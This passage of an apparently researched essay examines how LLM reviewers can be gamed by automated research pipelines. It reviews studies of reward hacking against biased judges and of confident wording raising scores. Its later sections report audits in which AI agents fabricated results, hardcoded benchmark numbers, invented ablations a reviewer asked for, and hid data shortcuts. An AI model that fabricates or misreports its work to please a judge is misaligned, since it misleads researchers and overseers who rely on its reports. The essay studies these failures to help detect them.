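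Nobody knows exactly which biases the judge had in these experiments. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced known biases by adding a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score if the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. In six of eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature, and its total score kept rising while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model did not discover the bonus during training, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature to begin with.

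The model tended to find a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On one dataset, it began to exploit a bonus for certain words at around step 116 and a bonus for self-praise at around step 478. If the same holds for research papers, polish would be among the first things a pipeline learns to exploit, because good papers often have it.

### More reviewers, and reviewers outside the loop

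Averaging the scores of several reviewers reduces only the errors they don't share, so it doesn't remove a bias they have in common. This is why Mueller's panel of eight LLMs was worth no more than three human reviewers.

In the best-of-100 example, suppose reviewers share 40% of the error variance and the other 60% is individual. A single reviewer picks a winner with an expected quality of 1.77. Averaging the scores of five reviewers raises that to 2.03, which is most of the possible gain, because infinitely many reviewers would raise it only to 2.12. Even then, 29% of the winner's score would be bias.

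LLM reviewers probably share biases, since they learn from much the same text. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers scored LLM-written papers higher than human-written ones on most topics. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports that, averaged over three reviewer models, changes to presentation alone raised scores by much more than scores usually vary between repeated reviews.

A held-out reviewer also cannot expose bias that it shares with the in-loop reviewer. Suppose one in-loop reviewer picks the best of 100 papers and gives it the expected score of 3.55. With the same 40:60 split, 1.77 of that score reflects quality, 0.71 shared bias and 1.06 the in-loop reviewer's own error. A held-out reviewer with the same shared bias would give the paper 2.48 on average. The developer would rightly conclude that the first score was too high, but would still overestimate the paper by 0.71.

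The trend in the two scores is often more informative than the gap between them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias in either judge cannot make one score rise while the other falls, so divergence during training means something else has gone wrong. But biases usually favour particular features and grow as training adds more of those features. Two reviewers that both favour long papers will give rising scores as papers get longer, so agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge detected the decline but underestimated it.

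A held-out reviewer also stops being held out once someone uses its scores for selection. For example, a developer might try twenty versions of a pipeline and release the one that the held-out reviewer scores highest.

### Worse methods without cheating

Selecting for publications can lower research standards even without language models. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Nobody cheats or chooses their effort strategically.

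In the simplest version, laboratories can publish only new positive results. At each step, one of the older laboratories closes, and one of the most successful laboratories starts a new one that inherits its methods with small random changes. A laboratory starts a study at each step with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Its chance of a false positive is W/(1 + (1 − W)e), where W is its chance of detecting a true effect, fixed at 0.8 in these runs.

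The formulas show that carelessness spreads because careless laboratories publish more. A laboratory with the starting effort of 75 begins a study at about 62% of steps, and 12.5% of its studies give a positive result. A laboratory with the minimum effort of 1 begins a study at every step, and 68% of its studies are positive. The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers, but 88% of its findings are false, compared with 36% for the careful one. In the simulation, effort steadily declined and false findings came to dominate the literature.

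Effort declined more slowly when half of all studies were replications and a laboratory's penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the value of a publication, but it still fell to the minimum. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation and found a coding error in the runs where laboratories' replication rates could evolve. With the error fixed, almost all research temporarily became replication, but the replications were careless and the main conclusion held.

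Something similar can happen in pipeline development. A developer tries variants of a pipeline, keeps the one with the best-scoring papers and makes the next variants from it. Each round takes days rather than the length of an academic career. If a variant that skips repeated runs produces more high-scoring papers, the developer keeps it, even if nobody wanted less rigour.

The parallel is inexact because a laboratory in the basic simulation faces no penalty for a false result, whereas an LLM reviewer catches some weak work and a developer can always read the code. The result also depends on which papers count. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens examined this in a follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*. Among other reforms, they consider registered reports, where a journal reviews a study's plan and commits to publishing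 the outcome, positive or negative. A pipeline could similarly have its reviewer judge the experimental plan before there are any results to present favourably.

### When pressure improves the work

Pressure from a judge can also make research better, as it does in a good doctoral programme. Judging research is often easier than doing it. For example, noticing that a paper lacks an important comparison takes less skill than carrying out the comparison well, so even a judge of modest skill may improve a capable writer's work.

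In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) deliberately made judging easier. They used language models to extract research goals from published papers, each with ten requirements that a good plan should meet. A model then learned to write plans, and a frozen copy of it graded them. Only the grader saw the requirements, so it could recognise a good plan without being able to write one. In an evaluation that took them 225 hours, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals.

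In early experiments the plans became much longer, because a longer plan meets more requirements by chance and LLM judges tend to favour length. Goel and colleagues therefore imposed a strict length limit on the final plan. They tested only the plans, so their result shows that optimising for the score produced plans experts liked better, but not whether the planned experiments would have worked.

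Vats and colleagues gave AppliedScientist 30 ICLR papers, most of them rejected, with their code. In each of five rounds, the system changed the code, ran new experiments and revised the text. An LLM reviewer with no memory of earlier versions then assessed the result. Scores rose steadily, and by much more than when the system got the same general instruction to improve the paper in every round. The held-out Stanford reviewer also gave later versions higher scores.

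AppliedScientist resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments. It resolved only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea, partly because Vats and colleagues did not allow it to replace a paper's central contribution. Still, pressure to score well seems to help most when the judge can identify a specific problem and the pipeline can fix it.

The judge must also be updated as the model that it scores changes. Gao and colleagues considered dividing reinforcement learning into k equal stages and training a new reward model on fresh human judgements before each. They calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, this would raise the final gold score by βd log k. The fresh judgements matter because they cover the kind of text that the model now writes. Switching to a newer LLM reviewer doesn't provide such judgements. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs exploitable rubrics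 before training begins, which should help against weaknesses that its developers can anticipate.

Selecting for high scores is likely to raise the real quality of a pipeline's research if the judge can see the relevant evidence, the pipeline can do missing work instead of wording the paper to hide the gap, and people regularly check the judge's scores on the pipeline's recent papers. Manuscript-only review often fails the first condition because the reviewer never sees the code.

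## What raises a score when the research stays the same

An LLM reviewer that sees only the manuscript can still judge a lot, such as whether the conclusions follow from the reported results. To find out how much its score depends on the reasoning and how much on the wording, researchers change one, leave the other alone, and have the same model score the original and edited papers. A good reviewer's score should barely change when only the wording is different, but it should fall when the edit breaks the reasoning.

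### Six features of style

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had two LLMs rewrite 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, chosen to cover the full range of human ratings. Each rewrite strengthened or weakened one of six stylistic features. Five reviewer models then scored the originals and the rewrites. The rewriting models were told to preserve the methods, reported values and findings, and a program checked that citations, equations, code and figures were still in place. The program did not check meaning, so some rewrites may have changed more than the style.

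The table gives the average change in the overall score compared with the original paper.

| Feature | Stronger version | Weaker version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
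| Complexity of words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Rewriting a paper changed its score by only about 0.01 on average across all twelve kinds of rewrite, but the score did depend on how strongly the paper made its case. For novelty and breadth, most of the gap between strongly and cautiously argued versions came from the cautious ones losing points, so a pipeline that carefully limits its claims to what it tested could lose about 0.3 points for doing so.

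Li and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. This made the reviewers harsher, lowering average scores by 1.36 points, but no less sensitive to style. The gap for evidence was larger with the strict prompt (0.72) than with the standard one (0.46).

### Confident and hedged versions

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied only hedging, the use of expressions such as "appears" and "tends to" to make a claim more tentative, but they used more papers and checked the content more thoroughly. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of which had been accepted. A model that measures factual consistency gave the confident versions 0.965 out of 1 and the hedged ones 0.895. Removing the words that express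 doubt or certainty raised the hedged versions' score to 0.935, so the hedges themselves accounted for part of the difference.

All six reviewer models scored the confident version above the hedged one more often than the reverse. The average gap ranged from about 0.1 points for GPT-5.5 to 0.8 for GLM-4.7. However, the hedged versions contained about nine times as many hedges as the originals, far more than most authors use. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The experiment is therefore better evidence that hedging lowers scores than that confidence raises them.

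Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided preference, favouring the confident version seven times as often as the hedged one. Its scores also matched those of ICLR's human reviewers most closely, and by the study's measure it agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another. A developer who checked only its agreement with human reviewers would have missed its preference for confident wording.

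### Rewriting whole papers

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models revise entire papers after an AI review, without any new experiments. They used 60 random ICLR 2026 submissions and tested all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewer models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every condition.

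The 0.45 is not purely an effect of style, because the content was not perfectly constant. One of the four sets of instructions told the rewriting model to manipulate the reviewer outright, and some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments did not support. But unsupported interpretations make a paper worse, so they hardly justify the higher scores.

The rewritten papers also became more alike. Baumann and colleagues converted each abstract and introduction into a list of numbers representing its language and content, and found that the average similarity between two papers' lists rose by 6.5% after rewriting. If many pipelines revise their papers to suit the same few reviewer models, style will probably become even less useful for telling the papers apart.

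Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, obtained a weaker result with many more papers. They used 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main language-processing conferences and scores papers from 1 to 5 in half points. They first measured how well six models agreed with the human reviewers. The best combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points, hardly better than the 0.68 from giving every paper a 2.5. The highest correlation between LLM and human scores was 0.385, compared with 0.264 between human reviewers, but each LLM score was paired with the closest human score for that paper, which inflates the LLM correlation.

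The scores also varied between repeated reviews and between prompts. Four of the models reviewed each paper three times with the same prompt, and for 40.5% of papers the three scores were not all the same. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4-mini's average error was 0.58 with its best prompt and 0.88 across all five prompts.

Hatzel and colleagues had one model, Qwen3.6-35B, review and edit every paper for ten rounds. They tried three kinds of editing instructions and, as a control, had the model score the unedited papers again.

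| Instructions to the editing model | Score rose | No change | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited papers scored again) | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits suggested | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Cosmetic edits only, others forbidden | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Any edits, including fabrication | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic edits, compared with 27% when nothing was edited. The edits therefore produced about nine percentage points more rises and six points fewer falls. This effect is small, considering that the editor was the same model as the reviewer and had ten attempts. Letting the model fabricate did not increase the effect, perhaps because it rarely did so or because the changes made the papers inconsistent.

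The "suggested" instructions were based on those of Baumann and colleagues, without the parts that could encourage deeper changes. Their effect did not reach the study's strict threshold for significance, so some of the 0.45 could have come from edits that went beyond style. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different reviewer models and a scale with half-point steps can hide small changes. Searching for favourable presentation can raise scores much more than a single pass, and *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* reports an average gain of 1.21 points from such a search.

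The reviewer's comments seem to add little when only the text can change. Li and colleagues strengthened all six features at once, then rewrote the papers again, with or without a review. The papers rewritten with a review scored no higher than the others. AppliedScientist, which could run new experiments, did benefit from specific criticism.

### Broken reasoning in intact prose

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) ran the opposite test in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They treat a paper as a chain in which results support conclusions and conclusions support a main finding. In the dropout paper, the result might be a gain of two percentage points, which supports the conclusion that rising dropout beats constant dropout. That conclusion would then support the main finding that developers of small language models should use rising dropout. Reducing the reported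 gain to almost nothing while keeping the conclusion would break the chain.

In one study, GPT-4o-mini introduced flaws into 133 accepted papers from machine learning and language-processing conferences, producing 391 damaged versions. Some edits weakened a result, some extended a conclusion to a result nobody had measured, and some overstated the finding, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. For comparison, the study also included 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout. Three researchers checked a sample of 92 damaged papers and judged that about 90% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness, although they often disagreed about individual cases.

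For each of a dozen reviewers, Dycke and Gurevych compared the damaging edits with the harmless ones and found no significant difference in their effect on the score, the tone of the review or the number of comments about soundness. The combined difference was at most 0.13 times the usual variation after harmless edits. It was 1.70 times that variation for a simulated reviewer that lowered its score for each flaw, so the test could have detected a reviewer that responded to the flaws.

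One overstated claim in an otherwise good paper may not deserve a much lower score, and no human reviewers took the same test. The result is still worrying, because a pipeline's revision loop can correct faulty reasoning only if the reviewer reacts to it.

The reviewers in this experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025, but results were not much better in later tests with the same papers. The system in *ProReviewer* (2026) mentioned the planted error in 27% of 115 papers. The AI Scientist-v2's reviewer, running on a much larger model from 2026, mentioned it in 21%. ProReviewer sometimes noted an error in its working log but left it out of the review.

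Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 contradictions in 55 ICLR 2026 submissions after confirming that a reader could find each one. Two older open models found 12.1% of them, or 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper. The models' scores for the unaltered papers hardly depended on quality. Their average for each group of papers was between 7.0 and 8.1, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. When Alharbi also gave the models the papers' figures, they found fewer errors and gave higher scores.

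An LLM reviewer may flag a problem in a paper without lowering the score. In the *BadScientist* experiments (2025), LLM reviewers often gave acceptance-level scores to papers they had flagged for integrity concerns.

### Clear writing as a real merit

Reviewers are supposed to value good writing because it makes a paper easier to check and more useful to readers, so some increase in score after a rewrite is deserved. Hatzel and colleagues acknowledge that the restructuring in their most successful setting may have improved some papers, but no human reviewers compared the versions, so we can't tell how many.

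Clarity doesn't explain the largest effects. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, emphasis on evidence and assertiveness about novelty changed the soundness and contribution scores more than the presentation score. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that reviewers criticised the presentation more often in a paper's hedged version, but this criticism had almost no correlation with the change in the overall score. The models' reviews were also less favourable about the hedged version's methods, theory and contribution, even though the research was the same.

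A more serious defence of rewarding confidence, that it carries information, makes some sense for human authors but much less for a pipeline. A researcher who hedges every sentence may know about a weakness that the paper doesn't mention, and a reviewer could sensibly take that into account. But a pipeline can easily choose a confident tone whether or not the experiment worked.

### Whether people are swayed too

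Human reviewers also respond to style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 controlled experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues in which reviewers rated abstracts lower when the same content was in less native-sounding English, though the evidence was preliminary. Researchers found that the journal *Stroke* accepted fewer submissions from countries where English is not the main language, even after allowing for other differences. In a simulated peer review, writing style had a modest link to recommendations to publish.

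These findings are mostly about language proficiency, which hardly affected the LLMs. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models compare native-sounding and non-native-sounding versions of the same 504 papers, and none of the models showed a significant preference. When the researchers told three of the models to give weight to style, all three clearly preferred the native-sounding versions, so the test could detect such a bias. LLM reviewers may be fairer than people in this respect.

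Few studies directly compare how a paper's writing affects model and human evaluations. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite one by Kousha and Thelwall, who found that in many fields the length and linguistic complexity of a text were more closely associated with ChatGPT's evaluations than with those of experts. That study compared different papers, so the longer and more complex ones may also have differed in quality. The most useful test would be to show the same original and rewritten papers to both people and models, but none of the rewriting experiments here did this.

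Baumann and colleagues argue that biases of the same size would do more harm in LLM reviewers than in human ones, because a rewrite that raises one LLM's score often raises other LLMs' scores too, while people's tastes vary more. In their data, two AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. The argument is stronger for an automated pipeline, because the same model scores its papers again and again.

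### When a fraction of a point decides

A shift of 0.45 on a ten-point scale is only about as large as the random variation between two reviews by a typical model. Unlike random variation, which can raise or lower a score, a bias moves the score of every paper that exploits it in the same direction.

The effect of the shift depends on the threshold. Suppose a reviewer's scores for a batch of papers follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and a rewrite adds 0.45 to one paper's score. If the paper needs a 5, its chance of passing rises from 50% to 67%. If it needs a 6, the chance rises from 16% to 29%. If only the top 1% pass, the chance triples to 3%. A small advantage raises the chance of passing by a larger factor when selection is stricter, and selection is very strict in a pipeline that keeps only its best paper out of 100.

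The experiment with confident and hedged versions shows the same thing in real scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted a score above 4.5 as an acceptance. The last column shows how much scores typically varied when the same model reviewed the same paper repeatedly.

| Reviewer | Average score, confident / hedged | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged | Standard deviation of repeated reviews |
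|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 / 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 / 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.2 / 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.49 |
| GLM-4.7 | 6.1 / 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% | 0.85 |

Many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were close to the acceptance threshold, so a gap of 0.4 points changed its verdict on nearly a quarter of the papers, mostly in favour of the confident version. Gemma 3 had a slightly larger gap but accepted almost everything, so its verdict hardly ever changed. Gemini's verdicts changed in both directions, about 1.5 times as often in favour of the confident version as against it. Many of these changes were probably due to chance, since its scores vary so much between repeated reviews.

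Small shifts therefore matter most for borderline papers, which are the ones a revision loop works on. A developer who revises only the papers that failed will also see their scores rise even if the revisions achieve nothing, because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low or high score to be followed by a more ordinary one. This may explain much of the difference Li and colleagues found when they had papers' evidence emphasised more. Papers that first scored between 1 and 3 gained about a point on average, while those that first scored 8 or more lost about 0.2. Scoring the unrevised papers again, as Hatzel and colleagues did, shows how much of the rise is due to chance.

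### Newer models

Some recent models find many more errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, including wrong numbers, faulty equations, misreported citations and contradictions. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 64% of the errors in the machine learning papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11%. Given nearly a thousand lines of instructions about what to check, they found 81%, 72% and 51%. The Stanford reviewer, which served as the held-out judge for ScientistTwo, found 41% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, although it read only the first 15 pages of each.

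These are large improvements on the older models, but the results also depend heavily on how hard the errors are to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. Current models solved the first version at once, so its developers had to make it harder by deleting information from the papers, such as how the researchers calculated a key measure. An unattended pipeline can easily leave out such details.

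Zubeldia and colleagues also did not measure whether finding an error lowered the score. The scores of newer models still depend on more than the work. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, carried out data science projects and graded their own and one another's. Models marked their own final submissions about 9 percentage points higher than the other models marked the same work. When a grader marked one submission three times, its marks differed by almost 4 points on average. The graders had the code and a report on whether it ran, which a manuscript-only reviewer lacks.

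Sensitivity to style varies among newer models too. GPT-5.5 was among the least affected in both experiments that tested it on individual features of style. Claude Sonnet 5 gave rewritten papers slightly lower scores than the originals on average, but still scored the assertive versions higher than the cautious ones. None of these style experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be less affected. A developer can test the intended reviewer by having it score a few dozen papers in three versions: the original, one with more confident wording, and one with a broken argument.

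## What is found when the code and logs are checked

When a paper reports an experiment that never ran, an agent has written something false and a judge has either missed it or rewarded it. It matters which of these failures a study has measured, because reducing the first takes more reliable agents and reducing the second takes better-informed judges. Someone has to check the code and logs to tell the two apart.

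### ResearchArena

Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Cornell University tested three commercial coding agents in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026). These agents are language models that can edit files and run programs on their own: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5. In the test environment, ResearchArena, each agent received a topic and short guidelines, then did the rest itself. It could review and revise its work up to three times at each stage. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields of computer science, for a total of 117 papers that cost about $9 each.

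Zhang and colleagues then evaluated every paper in three ways. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer read the manuscript. The three agents reviewed it with read-only access to the folder where the author had worked. Two of the researchers went through the manuscript, the artifacts and the reviews together.

| Agent | Stanford reviewer, manuscript only | Review with artifacts | Paper disagrees with its artifacts | Fake or faulty references | Underpowered experiments |
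|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 when scored on the manuscript alone, between the averages for 100 rejected ICLR 2025 papers (5.34) and 100 accepted ones (5.59). FARS's papers, which cost about $1,040 each, averaged 5.06.

The Stanford reviewer's scores barely separate good human-written papers from weaker ones. Its averages for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differ by only 0.25 points, while the human reviewers' averages differ by 1.52. This comparison favors the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted. Even so, if the Stanford reviewer's scores are roughly normally distributed, a 0.25-point gap means that a random accepted paper outscores a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.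 Claude Code's average score comes from 39 papers and is uncertain by about 0.2 points either way, so it can't show whether those papers score closer to the accepted or the rejected group.

The same reviewer's written recommendations are less favourable to the agents. Zhang and colleagues read each review and classified it as an acceptance or a rejection. They counted acceptances for 76% of the papers ICLR had accepted, 52% of those it had rejected, 41% of Claude Code's papers, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's.

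Average scores were 0.42 to 0.86 points lower when the reviewers could see the artifacts. This drop cannot all be attributed to what the artifacts revealed, because the reviewers and the review form also changed. Among the artifact-aware reviewers, Codex gave the 117 papers an average score of 2.9, Claude Code 3.9 and Kimi Code 5.7. If Kimi Code had been the only artifact-aware reviewer, all three agents' papers would have scored higher than they did with the Stanford reviewer.

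Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top venue. No paper averaged above 6 in the artifact-aware review, where the acceptance threshold was 8. The researchers' audit is better evidence than these scores. The threshold is strict, and no human papers went through the same review, so the scores alone don't show how far the agents are behind people.

### What the auditors found

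The auditors concentrated on facts they could check, such as whether a number in a paper matches the results file. They found disagreements between the paper and its artifacts in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. These figures include papers that report a different training setting from the one in the code, so they are not rates of outright invention.

Some papers contained made-up claims, though. Kimi Code wrote one about DU-VPT, a method for adapting an image model to new conditions. The paper's code contained prewritten benchmark figures and added random variation to them to produce the "results". In a paper on compilers, Claude Code claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs, but its files covered only 20.

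Codex rarely misreported anything, partly because it attempted less. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per project, compared with 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often presented the result as a pilot study. The Stanford reviewer, which sees only the manuscript, gave one such paper 6.3, well above the average for accepted ICLR papers, even though its title called it a "12-item" pilot. The artifact-aware reviewers gave it 4.7.

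ResearchArena is strong evidence that agents misreport even when no outside reviewer asks them for anything. All three agents had the same topics, guidelines and opportunities to revise, but their rates of disagreement differed by a factor of 15. The agents did review their own drafts, so they were still under some pressure to please a judge.

Kimi Code's paper on compressing models trained with privacy protection got 5.3 from the Stanford reviewer, which judges only the manuscript. That was about a point above Kimi Code's average, but all three artifact-aware reviewers gave the paper 0.

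When Zhang and colleagues reran Codex's projects in eight fields on much more powerful machines, its average artifact-aware score fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.3. Codex's weakness was apparently in designing experiments, which extra computing power does not fix.

### A reviewer's request and an invented answer

Unlike ResearchArena's agents, Jr. AI Scientist, a system from the University of Tokyo, had an outside reviewer to satisfy. It starts from a published paper and its code, tries to beat the published method, and writes up the result. A writing agent then revises the draft three times, partly in response to reviews by GPT-4o.

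Miyai and colleagues scored the finished papers with DeepReviewer, which had played no part in the revisions. Three papers, which a researcher had picked from 18 after checking the text and code, averaged 5.75. All 18 averaged 5.30, and the best rival system averaged 4.50. For one of the starting papers, the researcher chose a draft that scored 6 over two that scored 6.25 and 6.50 but contained more false numbers and claims. A developer who kept the top-scoring draft would have picked a less accurate paper. This is only one case, but cases like it make best-of-n selection by review score risky.

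The Agents4Science conference rejected papers from an earlier version of the system. Its AI reviewers praised the thorough ablation studies and clear presentation, but criticised the small gains, the lack of comparisons with other methods and the limited theory. None of these criticisms was about whether the experiments took place.

Miyai and colleagues name "review-score hacking" as a risk in their report on the project. In the exchange described earlier, the reviewer requested more ablation studies and the writing agent made some up, though nobody had trained or told it to deceive the reviewer. The reviewer then rewarded the false data, so both the agent and the reviewer failed. Miyai and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

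Telling the writing agent not to invent data was not enough by itself. Giving it a complete, well-organised summary of the real results helped more, which suggests that some fabrication happens because the agent lacks the information it needs. Having a program turn the ablation results into finished tables also greatly reduced copying errors.

Even after these changes, at least two of the three selected papers described side experiments that were never run. The invented experiments were in the ablation and analysis passages, where even a careful reader might not look for them. In another paper, the agent described a step that was in the code but switched off.

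### Choices that leave no trace in the paper

A paper can mislead even if every number in it is real. Suppose the pipeline tries thirty versions of rising dropout and reports only the one that does best on the test set. The test set is supposed to measure how a method performs on data that played no part in its development, but here the pipeline has used it to choose the method. Readers of the paper wouldn't know about the other twenty-nine versions.

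Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this and similar problems in two systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They invented a task that could not have been in any model's training data, in which a program must work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

One check for selective reporting used five completed experiments from each of several projects, ranked by their results on training and validation data. The test results were then swapped so that the lowest-ranked experiment had the best test result. A selection step that ignored test results would have picked the same experiments before and after the swap.

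| Experiment the system selected | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, swapped | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Both systems shifted towards good test results, AI Scientist-v2 much more strongly. The fault is in the judge, which here means the pipeline step that chooses which experiment goes forward, not a peer reviewer. The agents ran the experiments and recorded the results correctly.

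In another test, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so no method could legitimately score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. AI Scientist-v2 still reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In five runs it had used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs and did not disclose it in either paper. The reason recorded in one run's log was faster prototyping.

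Luo and colleagues found only some of the problems they looked for. Neither system trained on the test data, and there was no sign that either chose metrics to make its results look better. Agent Laboratory mostly used the first four benchmarks on the list rather than selecting easy ones.

Logs and code made these problems much easier to detect. Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check projects for four kinds of fault. Half of the projects contained the fault it was looking for. From the paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. For selective reporting, the share of cases it caught rose from 32% to 67%. The researchers planted some of the faults by hand, and these may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

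The detector also wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the detector's warnings would be correct. Newer models would probably do better, but the example shows that access to the artifacts doesn't guarantee an accurate audit.

### Tracing every claim to its source

A pipeline can keep track of its evidence as it writes, instead of looking for errors after the paper is finished. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system built on this principle, which they call a chain of evidence. Every cited work must exist in a scholarly database, every number must trace back to a recorded output, and every description of a method must match the code. Conclusions must follow from claims that have passed these checks.

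ScientistOne's writing agent starts with a narrative summary of the research that tags every factual claim with the location of its evidence, such as a line in an experiment log. An ordinary program checks that the evidence exists and that the main score is right. A language model then looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and the system corrects or removes whatever fails before writing the paper. Rewording can introduce new errors, so another check compares the finished text with the evidence. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims matched the cited log line to within 5%.

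Meng and colleagues also audited 15 papers each from ScientistOne and four other systems. The tasks were problems in computer systems, such as routing data cheaply between cloud providers. ScientistTwo's audit later used the same four kinds of check.

| System | Reported score reproduced | Broke the task's rules | Invented references | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
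| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The comparison somewhat favours ScientistOne, because its team also built the audit and the other systems were not designed for these tasks. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2 with the others on rule-breaking or on whether the method matched the code, because its search design suits these tasks poorly, which distorts both results.

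All five systems ran on the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the differences between them come from how their developers built them. ResearchArena instead tested three different agents in the same set-up. Together, the two studies suggest that false reporting depends on both the model and the pipeline around it.

AutoResearchClaw has a design fault. The stages that write its papers are given no information about how the final code works, so they make up the missing details. One paper describes an algorithm called STAR with three distinctive features, none of which is in the code, although the reported score is within about 3% of the true one. In AI Scientist-v2, the writing model receives results from every stage of the search. In four of the seven papers whose scores failed to reproduce, it reported a score from a different run than the one that produced the submitted code. One paper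 reported 25.39, but the submitted code had scored 22.79. The reported score was too good in three of the four papers and too low in the fourth.

Tracking evidence did not seem to hurt the papers' review scores. ScholarPeer, which read only the manuscripts, gave ScientistOne an average of 4.5 and the other systems between 1.9 and 3.4. The systems differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the checks raised the score. But Meng and colleagues point out that many rejected papers contradicted their own data, and ScientistOne's checks remove some of those contradictions.

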